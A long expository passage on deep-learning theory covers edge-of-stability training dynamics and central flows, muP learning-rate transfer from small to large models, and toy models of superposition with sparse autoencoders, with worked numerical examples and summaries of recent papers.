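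*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example in which the balance is easy to check. The example has two weights, x across a valley and y along it, and the sharpness on the valley floor equals y. Each step changes y by η(ε − ½x²), where ε is a small constant. While x is close to zero, y rises and the valley gets sharper. At y = 2/η the oscillations in x begin, and y can stay level on average only if x² averages 2ε. We can therefore calculate the typical size of the oscillations without a simulation. For ε = 0.01, it must be about 0.14.

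Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of image network, trained on part of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and three kinds of sequence network, including a transformer, trained to sort lists. For each, they started ordinary training and the central flow from the same weights and compared the two. The central flow generally stayed close to training, much closer than gradient flow did. In one image network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. Gradient flow then diverged from training, while the central flow stayed close to it. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve.

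These last results are the strongest evidence, because the central flow predicts the size of the oscillations and the path without assuming either. It does assume that the sharpness never exceeds 2/η, a limit that had already been observed, so matching that limit doesn't count in its favor.

The central flow matches actual training less closely as the learning rate increases, and less closely for cross-entropy, the loss normally used for classification and language models, than for squared error. The match is also often poor in networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, because the argument requires a smooth loss. Calculating a central flow takes far more computing than the training it describes, so all of the tests used small networks, and it can't save computing by replacing a training run. It is useful for explaining the learning rate, which sets the speed of training and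 also limits how sharp a region the weights may enter.

If that account is right, sharpness should start rising again when someone lowers the learning rate in the middle of training, because the lower rate raises the limit. The 2021 paper had already reported this.

The averaged equations also let researchers remove one effect and keep the rest, which nobody can do in real training. Cohen and colleagues removed the push towards lower sharpness from the equations for RMSProp, a training method that gives each weight its own step size according to how large its recent gradients have been. The averaged path then entered sharper regions, where the method takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. With plain gradient descent, the same push slows training. I doubt many people would have guessed this difference from the loss curves alone.

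### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The central flow began as a heuristic argument, and Berthier has since described conditions under which it follows from gradient descent. The slope along the valley's floor must be very small compared with the steepness of its walls, and ε is the ratio of the two. Three processes then happen at different speeds. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the oscillations grow and shrink over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow describes only the drift. Berthier calls his results strongly supported conjectures because his method does not bound the error. He also still has to assume that the sharpness stays within the limit.

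Two competing models keep the middle process. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and length. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillations. Because the oscillations take time to grow, the sharpness in *Edge Flow* overshoots 2/η before settling, as it does in real training, while the central flow holds it at 2/η from the start. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives both the rod flow and the central flow from one function and shows that averaging the rod flow over the middle process gives the central flow. It also extends both flows to training methods with momentum, where each step continues part of the previous one. These methods include Adam and AdamW, which are much closer to what practitioners use.

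None of these models explains why the sharpness rises. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) studies this with a minimal model and finds that more training data, more layers and larger batches make the rise larger. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that the sharpness rises only if the network would settle at a higher sharpness than it starts with and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase.

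### Random batches and language models

Cohen and colleagues calculated every gradient from all the training examples. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, which makes training noisy. The noise strengthens the push towards low sharpness, but they are not sure that a noisy run fluctuates around a single smooth path. A theory might still predict the run's loss curve without predicting its weights.

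Evidence from language models is recent and mostly indirect, because measuring their sharpness takes too much computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a proxy that takes less. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, this proxy fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions change when one adds small random numbers to its weights. By this measure, sharpness increased in five language models as their developers lowered the learning rate, which fits the prediction from small networks. However, increases in these indirect measures do not prove that the models were at the limit.

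The training method also matters. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to a billion weights using a version of Muon without momentum. Muon is becoming a common training method for language models. A suitably redefined sharpness still levelled off, but it did not determine whether successive steps reversed each other. In plain gradient descent, steps reverse each other when sharpness is at its limit. With Muon, larger batches brought the steps closer to complete reversal.

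### What the learned patterns mean

The deep linear network theory needs a simple summary of the data, the correlation matrix, to predict what the network will learn and when. The central flow, by contrast, works with any smooth loss, including one computed from real photographs, because it doesn't model the network or data behind the loss. Cohen and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot be used to determine which layers cause the sharpness to rise, or how avoiding sharp regions affects what a network learns.

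Even the linear theory does not explain what the learned patterns mean. In the example with two items, the patterns are easy to interpret only because there are so few inputs and outputs. With photographs, a pattern may combine thousands of pixels, and its strength does not reveal whether it corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Saxe and colleagues' solution also does not determine what each hidden neuron responds to, because any rotation of the hidden layer mixes the patterns across its neurons without changing the learning curves. Two networks can therefore learn the same things at the same times while their individual neurons respond to different mixtures of patterns.

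## Tuning a large network from a small one

The equations in the previous section take the learning rate as given, but someone has to choose it. People usually train the network several times with different rates and keep the best one. This is rarely practical for a large language model, because a single training run may take most of the available computing power. Instead, people tune a small network and use its settings for the large one. Until a few years ago this was unreliable, because the best learning rate changes with network size.

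The small network used for tuning takes less compute to rerun than the large one, but it may still have 40 million weights, and nobody could solve it by hand. The simple analytic model here is an argument about sums, which gives the factor by which a setting should change as a network gets wider.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The sum of n numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, typically has a size of about √n because most of the numbers cancel. That is 16 for 256 numbers and 64 for 4,096. If all the numbers have the same sign, nothing cancels and the sum has size n.

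In a hidden layer of width n, each neuron adds up n products of weights and activations. These products mostly cancel while the weights are still random, so programmers give the starting weights a typical size of 1/√n to keep the sum near 1.

A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way rather than at random. If a larger sum would lower the loss on some training example, the step raises the weights on positive activations and lowers the weights on negative ones, so all n changes increase the sum. Adam, like RMSProp, adjusts for the size of each weight's recent gradients, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step. If the activations have a size of about 1, the sum changes by about nη.

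| | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Typical starting sum | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the sum after one step at a rate of 0.001 | 0.256 | 4.1 |
| Rate that changes the sum by 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |

In a network 16 times as wide, a learning rate that suits the narrow network changes the sums by four times their starting size in a single step. The wide network's hidden layers need a sixteenth of that learning rate to get the same effect as in the narrow one.

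Other layers need different treatment. The first layer of a language model, called the embedding, looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. It does not add anything up across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. If all layers share one rate, as they do under standard settings, either the hidden layers change too fast or the embedding learns too slowly. (With plain gradient descent the factors are different, because the size of a step then depends on the size of the gradient.)

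In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how the best learning rate changes with width in a simple image network with standard settings and plain gradient descent. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best rate changed by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest, and could even make training fail.

The argument about sums gives the ratio between two learning rates but not the rates themselves. Suppose someone wants to multiply a sum of n random terms by a constant c so that the result has a typical size of 2. Then c must be 2/√n, which is 0.125 for 256 terms and 0.031 for 4,096. Arithmetic gives the √n, but the person has to choose the 2. The corresponding number in a network is a base learning rate, which depends on the data and the design, and people still find it by trial and error.

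### Lazy and rich networks

Theorists study the effect of width by letting it go to infinity. There are two such limits, which differ in how strongly the network scales down its output. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from n hidden neurons, multiplied by either 1/√n or 1/n, and training has to change the output by 1. If all the contributions move in the same direction, each has to change by only 1/√n when the multiplier is 1/√n. That is 1/16 at width 256, 1/64 at width 4,096 and zero in the limit. When the multiplier is 1/n, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width.

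With the 1/√n multiplier, the activations inside a very wide network hardly change from their random starting values during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Researchers call such a network lazy. With the 1/n multiplier, the network is rich, meaning that its internal features keep changing however wide it is.

The lazy limit came first, and its learning equations can be solved. Because the weights barely move, the output is almost a linear function of them, with slopes that stay fixed from the start. Jacot and two colleagues showed in 2018 that the course of training then depends on a single function, the neural tangent kernel:

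K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output, and the gradients are with respect to the weights at the start of training. The kernel measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. With squared error and a small learning rate, the list r of errors on the training examples follows

dr/dt = −Kr

With two examples, K might be 1 for each example with itself and 0.5 between them. An error that is the same on both then shrinks at a rate of 1.5, while equal and opposite errors shrink at a rate of 0.5. By t = 2, 5 per cent of the shared error remains, compared with 37 per cent of the opposite errors. As in the deep linear case, the network first learns what the examples have in common, but here both kinds of error shrink from the start, with no plateau.

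According to Simon and colleagues, this theory accurately predicts linearised networks' average error on new data. It also shows how a network's design makes some functions easier to learn than others. But a lazy network cannot adapt its features to the data, so the theory often predicts that networks need many more examples than they do.

An experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeat, shows that the distinction also matters at ordinary widths. The experimenters trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

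Since practical networks learn features, theorists needed a limit in which features change. Several groups found one for networks with a single hidden layer. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how each layer's starting weights and learning rate must depend on width for a deep network to keep learning features as it gets wider. They called these rules the maximal update parameterization, or muP. With the Adam optimizer, muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width and leaves the embedding's learning rate unchanged. It also makes the last layer's starting weights much smaller.

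Another muP rule concerns transformers, the kind of network used for most language models. A transformer compares two pieces of text by multiplying two lists of d numbers term by term and adding up the products. The standard design divides the total by √d, which is right if the lists are unrelated, but training makes them related, so muP divides by d instead.

A simpler method keeps the standard starting weights and divides one learning rate for the whole network by the width. With plain gradient descent, this keeps training stable, but the network becomes lazy as it gets wider. muP avoids this, though it guarantees only that features will change, not which ones the network will learn. The argument doesn't depend on what the data are about, so the sixteenfold reduction is the same for a network trained on English and one trained on computer code.

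### From 40 million weights to 6.7 billion

The 2022 paper turned these rules into a tuning method. A practitioner sets up the large network according to muP, tunes a narrower version of it by trial and error, and copies the settings to the large one. The rules then adjust each layer's learning rate for the change in width.

In a test on German-to-English translation, the full network had 40 million weights and the narrow one had 4 million. For the same amount of computing, Yang and colleagues could try five combinations of settings on the full network or 64 on the narrow one. Over 25 repetitions of the search, searching on the narrow network led to slightly better and more consistent translations. Without muP, copying settings from the narrow network to the full one made training fail.

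They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a network with 13 million. These trials together took about as much computing as training BERT-large once. With the resulting settings, BERT-large had a loss of 1.683 on new text, compared with 1.731 with the settings its developers had published.

The largest test used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The small model used to tune it had about 40 million weights and a width of 256, which is the sixteenfold change shown in the table. The search took 7 per cent of the computing needed to train the large model. The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

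The paper acknowledges that the models in that comparison differed in more than their settings. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the tuned model used higher-precision arithmetic because it kept failing at the usual precision. The translation and BERT results are better evidence that the method finds good settings. The GPT-3 test does show that settings from a network 168 times smaller could produce a good model.

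The method also had limits from the start. Yang and colleagues found that the small network should be at least about 256 wide and train for about 5,000 steps. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data did not transfer to the large network, because the right values depend on how much data there is.

Developers of several openly documented language models have since used versions of muP. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, among others. For commercial models there are only hints, such as configuration files for Grok-2 that suggest muP was used.

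### Depth, batch size and training length

Large models are usually also deeper than small ones, and they train for longer on larger batches. The original theory covers width only.

Each block of a transformer adds its result to a running total. With L blocks, the total grows as √L if the results are unrelated and as L if they are aligned. Dividing each block's result by either √L or L therefore gives a well-behaved limit of infinite depth. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit matters more.

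*Don't be lazy* (2025) argues for a set of rules called CompleteP, which divides by L. Other rules can leave some layers lazy even when the learning rate transfers, and CompleteP used 12 to 34 per cent less computing than the best earlier method. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also found that a rule modelled on the square-root version did not transfer across depths with a training method based on Muon. But Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, got good transfer with either divisor, and their largest model did slightly better with √L. Using width rules alone is risky. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer image network worked for wider networks of the same depth but not for a much deeper one.

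Mlodozeniec and colleagues scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a rule that also comes from adding up random terms. Each gradient is an average over the batch and contains both signal and noise. When noise dominates, Adam's steps are mostly random moves of size η, the learning rate, and N of them add up to about η√N. A batch four times as large needs a quarter as many steps to get through the same data, so doubling the learning rate leaves the total noise unchanged, since 2η√(N/4) = η√N. The total signal is unchanged too. The larger batch halves the noise in each gradient, so signal makes up about twice as large a share of each step. Each step is also twice as long, so it carries about four times as much signal, which offsets the smaller number of steps.

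If the batch size stays the same and training lasts four times as long, the best learning rate is about half as high. This keeps the total noise the same while the total signal doubles. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the pattern by experiment and offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Under this square-root rule, the best learning rate falls in proportion to training length raised to the power 0.5. An earlier study had fitted powers between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size.

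They combined all these rules to carry settings from a model with 50 million weights to a training run with about 600 times as much computing. They also tuned 13 types of component separately. The small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss when each setting had a single value for the whole network. After the transfer, the separate settings still made training 1.32 times as fast. The smaller gain may mean that some of the separate settings did not transfer perfectly, or that separate settings matter less in large models. All the experiments used the same collection of text and the same schedule for lowering the learning rate.

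### Why a narrow network is a good enough guide

An infinite-width limit guarantees that the best settings eventually stop changing as the network gets wider, but not that they have nearly stopped at a width of 256. Yang and colleagues described this as a puzzle, because the narrow network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to be close to the infinite-width value, yet its loss must still be far from its infinite-width value, or there would be no reason to train a larger network.

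Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best rate settles at a value above zero. It applies to deep linear networks in which only the hidden layers learn. For one training example and one step of gradient descent, the result is easy to follow. Suppose the network has L hidden layers and the input has a typical size of 1. Under muP, a very wide network starts with an output near zero, and each layer's step moves the output by η times the correct answer y. The output after the step is therefore Lηy, which equals y when

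η = 1/L

With four layers, the best rate is 0.25. In a network of finite width, the steps of different layers also interact, but these interactions shrink as the width grows. The best rate approaches its limit at least as fast as 1/√n, so 16 times the width reduces the likely error about fourfold. In this toy model, one can calculate the learning rate itself, not just a ratio. Hayou also proves that, for any fixed number of steps, the best rate settles as the width grows, and that under standard settings it falls towards zero.

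Whether this makes tuning on a small network worthwhile depends on how fast the best rate settles. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare two quantities that shrink as a network gets wider: the distance of its loss from the final value, and the distance of its best setting from the final value. Near the best setting the loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so an error in the setting costs an amount proportional to its square. If the loss gap shrinks as n^(−α) and the setting gap as n^(−β), tuning a small network beats tuning the large one directly when

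β > α/2

In a small transformer trained with Adam, α was about 0.52. Making the network 16 times wider therefore cut the loss gap by a factor of about 4.2, and the error in the learning rate had to fall by a factor of more than 2.1. In fact, the best learning rate at width 128 was nearly the best at every width up to 2,048.

To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split the fall in loss at each step into a part from the 60 most effective directions in each layer and a remainder. The first part accounted for most of the improvement, was almost the same at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. The remainder improved with width but depended little on the learning rate. If this is right, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network suits a wide one because the narrow network already contains the few directions that determine the rate, and extra width improves the remainder. In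 an image network, the most effective directions mostly helped with easy examples and the remainder with hard ones.

This would fit the low-dimensional training paths that Mao and colleagues found, but the evidence is qualitative, and muP alone does not ensure it. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, a function that takes very many neurons to represent. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width increased, and based on the fitted exponents, tuning a small network first had no advantage over tuning the large one directly. On another artificial task, the best rate was steady at smaller widths but jumped at 8,192. With the Muon optimizer, the improvement came from many more directions, and the learning rate transferred less well.

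Training length is another gap in the theory. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) prove fast transfer for a simple linear network if the number of steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. When developers of language models increase the training data in proportion to the number of weights, the number of steps grows as the square of the width, much faster than the proof allows.

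### How much is due to muP?

The calculation behind the table considers one training example at a time. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of about a million words and word fragments, called tokens. Kosson and colleagues work out the effect of this averaging in a simplified case where the tokens are unrelated. A token's own part of the update is aligned with its activations, so its effect on the sum is proportional to the width n. Each of the B other tokens adds a random effect of about √n, and together these add up to about √(Bn). This is larger than the token's own effect by a factor of √(B/n), which is about 23 for a million tokens and a width of 2,048. The change in the sum then grows as √n instead of n.

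Tokens pull in similar directions early in training, so the original calculation works at first. In the table, changing the weights by 1 per cent changes the sum by 16 per cent at width 256 and by 64 per cent at width 4,096. Kosson and colleagues trained language models and found that this dependence on width soon disappeared. A 1 per cent change in a layer's weights then changed its output by about 1 per cent at either width. After that, muP's smaller steps should make a network that is 16 times wider learn about four times too slowly.

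They found that weight decay prevents this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is another hyperparameter. The shrinking eventually balances the growth from training, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If muP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, this fraction is four times smaller in the wide network than in the small one. Raising λ sixteenfold makes the fraction the same at both widths. In runs with models of up to a billion weights, the learning rate transferred well only when λ rose.

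By this account, muP mainly shrinks a wide network's steps early in training, and weight decay later cancels the reduction. To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed muP's reduction and instead raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The usual linear increase gave poor transfer. A slower, exponential increase that started at a sixteenth of the full rate worked well, although it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

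Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found a different main cause. They trained language models with all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and standard settings, and found that nearly all of muP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Raising that rate alone made the standard version transfer as well as muP, and lowering it in muP made training unstable.

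The two studies asked different questions, so their results need not conflict. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard version already divides every learning rate by the width and raises λ to match, so their experiment could not measure the effect of either change. Kosson and colleagues asked what happens when the learning rate in the hidden layers is not reduced. Together, the studies suggest that a wide network needs smaller steps in its hidden layers at the start, steps of the same relative size later, and an embedding that learns fast enough throughout. muP with the right weight decay provides all three, but other rules can too. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) had already found that standard settings transfer if each layer's learning rate changes with width in the right way.

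The right weight decay for longer training is still unknown. When Kalra and Barkeshli increased the training data along with model size, more weight decay made the loss of large models more sensitive to small errors in the transferred learning rate. A different rule for weight decay kept the best learning rate steadier but changed how the loss varied around it. Kalra and Barkeshli trained each configuration only once, on one text dataset and at a fixed depth.

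## A toy model of how networks store features

To find out what a network has learned, researchers first looked at what activates each neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time.

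One possible reason is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a toy model at the AI company Anthropic to find out whether and when training can produce it.

### More features than dimensions

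The model takes a list x of n feature values, squeezes it into a list h of only m numbers, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the m-dimensional space. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction term by term, adds up the products and adds a bias from the list b.

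The data are artificial, so the experimenters know the true features, which nobody does for a real network. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are independent of each other. Each also has an importance I, which multiplies its squared error in the loss:

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)²

Without the ReLU, this is a deep linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues solved. However sparse the features are, it does best by giving the m most important ones a dimension each and ignoring the rest, because storing another feature would add more error through overlap than it removed. With the ReLU, the network does the same as long as most features are active most of the time. When the features are sparse, it stores more than m of them.

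### The pentagon

Elhage and colleagues found that when a model has two dimensions in which to store five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the features' directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If all the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

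Suppose only A is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero without changing A. A bias of −0.31 on every output also removes the interference at B and E, but it lowers A from 1 to 0.69.

Trained networks recover part of this loss by using longer directions. If the squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, A comes out at 1 and its neighbours at zero. Weaker values still come out too low; a feature at 0.5, for example, comes out at 0.28.

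The model makes errors when several features are active at once. The table gives the outputs for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

| Active features, each with value 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbouring features reinforce each other when both are active. But A and C cancel almost completely, and the network outputs only B, which is absent. If all five features are active, their directions add up to zero, and the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one. A network that gave two features a dimension each would still recover those two.

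The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if such combinations are rare. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have just one. An error of 0.31 on that feature gives a squared error of about 0.1. Storing only two of the five features would give an average squared error of 0.6, because three times out of five the active feature would be one the network does not store. When each feature is active half the time, only 16 per cent of the non-empty inputs have a single active feature, and the cancellations dominate.

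### An abrupt change

Elhage and colleagues studied how a network goes from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, with positive values of h representing the first and negative values the second.

Let p be the probability that a feature is active, 1 the importance of the first feature and I that of the second. If the network ignores the second feature, the best it can do is to output that feature's average value, and the loss is

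I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it stores both in opposite directions without a bias, it makes no error when only one is active. When both are active, they partly cancel, and both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is

(1 + I) p²/6

For equally important features, the two losses are the same at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, they are the same at p = 0.16. In each case, the best weight for the second feature jumps between 0 and −1 at that point. The loss is continuous there but its slope is not, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

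Elhage and colleagues calculated a diagram of these regions and compared it with ten trained networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. The networks showed the same kind of sudden change. The small model therefore passes the test of predicting what a parameter change will do, although the "full system" has only two weights.

Larger versions of the toy model have many such changes. In a network with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature occupies:

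D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the feature's direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. The denominator is 1 if no other feature overlaps with this one. For a pentagon it is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension. As the features became sparser, their shares clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 1/2 for an opposite pair, rather than falling smoothly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, and that real networks would look messier.

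As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks that distort a feature's output. An attacker can do this by changing an input slightly along all the directions that overlap with that feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

If large networks store features in this way, it should be possible to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that does roughly the reverse of the toy model. It turns a short list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from these:

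x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

In this formula, x stands for the activations, f_i for the value of feature i, and d_i for its direction. The training loss is the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. The point that represents A with a value of 1 could also represent a mixture of B and E with a value of 1.62 each. Both descriptions fit perfectly, but the values sum to 1 in the first and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is right. The penalty can also select the wrong description. If A and C are both active with a value of 1, the resulting point lies exactly in the direction of B, and the description with the smallest sum is B alone with a value of 0.62.

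Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation records, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Many of these features, such as those for DNA sequences and legal language, had a much clearer meaning than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model by Anthropic. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and the researchers could use features to steer the model's behaviour.

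Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues realised when they tried to train networks without it. For example, suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the network predicts that word correctly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though no directions overlap. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

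### Do the autoencoders find the right features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, but researchers can test whether the autoencoder's features are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this with probes, simple classifiers that detect some property of a text from a model's activations. For each of 113 classification tasks, the researchers tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. Adding probes based on autoencoder features to the options changed the selection in 14 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. The features also did not help when training examples were scarce or mislabelled, where the researchers had expected an advantage.

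In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

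The team made research on improving autoencoders a lower priority. It still saw some use for the features, which had quickly revealed formatting differences between the datasets that a probe could have exploited. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that the model may not have a single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be right not to find one. Their test shows that the features work poorly for this task, but not that they are wrong.

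Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this ambiguity by returning to artificial data. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four current designs of autoencoder. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the others recovered almost none.

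These data satisfied the toy model's assumptions, including independence, so a wrong theory of superposition cannot explain the failures. The failures show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal autoencoders for real language models with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly so. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's knowledge. In one of these versions, however, directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that can bring a random direction much closer to a feature, raising the cosine between them from about 0.02 to 0.6. Its scores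 therefore do not mean that random directions are as good as learned ones, only that the usual scores are a poor way to tell them apart.

A further doubt is that retraining an autoencoder may not reproduce the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, reports that this can happen even when the autoencoders have similar functional behaviour.

Even with the right features, it would be difficult to explain how a network uses them. Because feature directions overlap, the weights can appear to connect two unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard this as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. This is partly why researchers who build surrogate networks from learned features have mostly explained one response at a time.

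### Why wider networks have lower loss

Superposition may also explain why larger language models do better. As the models grow, their loss falls roughly as a constant plus a power of their size. Developers use this relationship, called a scaling law, to plan training runs. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to investigate why the loss follows a power law.

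In their version, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency falls more steeply when α is larger. The researchers used a special form of weight decay to set the amount of superposition independently of the data.

With little superposition, the network stores the m most common features almost perfectly and ignores the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If there are very many features and α is above 1, this total falls as

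L ∝ m^(−(α−1))

The result depends heavily on the data. Doubling the width m cuts the loss by 13 per cent when α = 1.2 and by 29 per cent when α = 1.5. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

With strong superposition the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be smaller than

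(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For the pentagon this is 3/8, which is also the average of 0.31² and 0.81², so the pentagon has as little overlap as possible by this measure. When n is much larger than m, the formula is close to 1/m. With 50,000 features, it gives 0.00098 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 for 2,000. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared interference and the loss, and the frequencies hardly matter. In the trained toy models this held for α up to about 1.5. For steeper declines the loss fell faster, as m^(−2(α−1)), because the remaining error came mostly from rare features with large overlaps. Liu and colleagues observed this last rule but could not fully derive it.

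They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's output. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss as a power of the width plus a constant for the part that does not depend on size, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla family, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy model predicts an exponent of 1, which means that doubling the width would remove 50 per cent of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 per cent.

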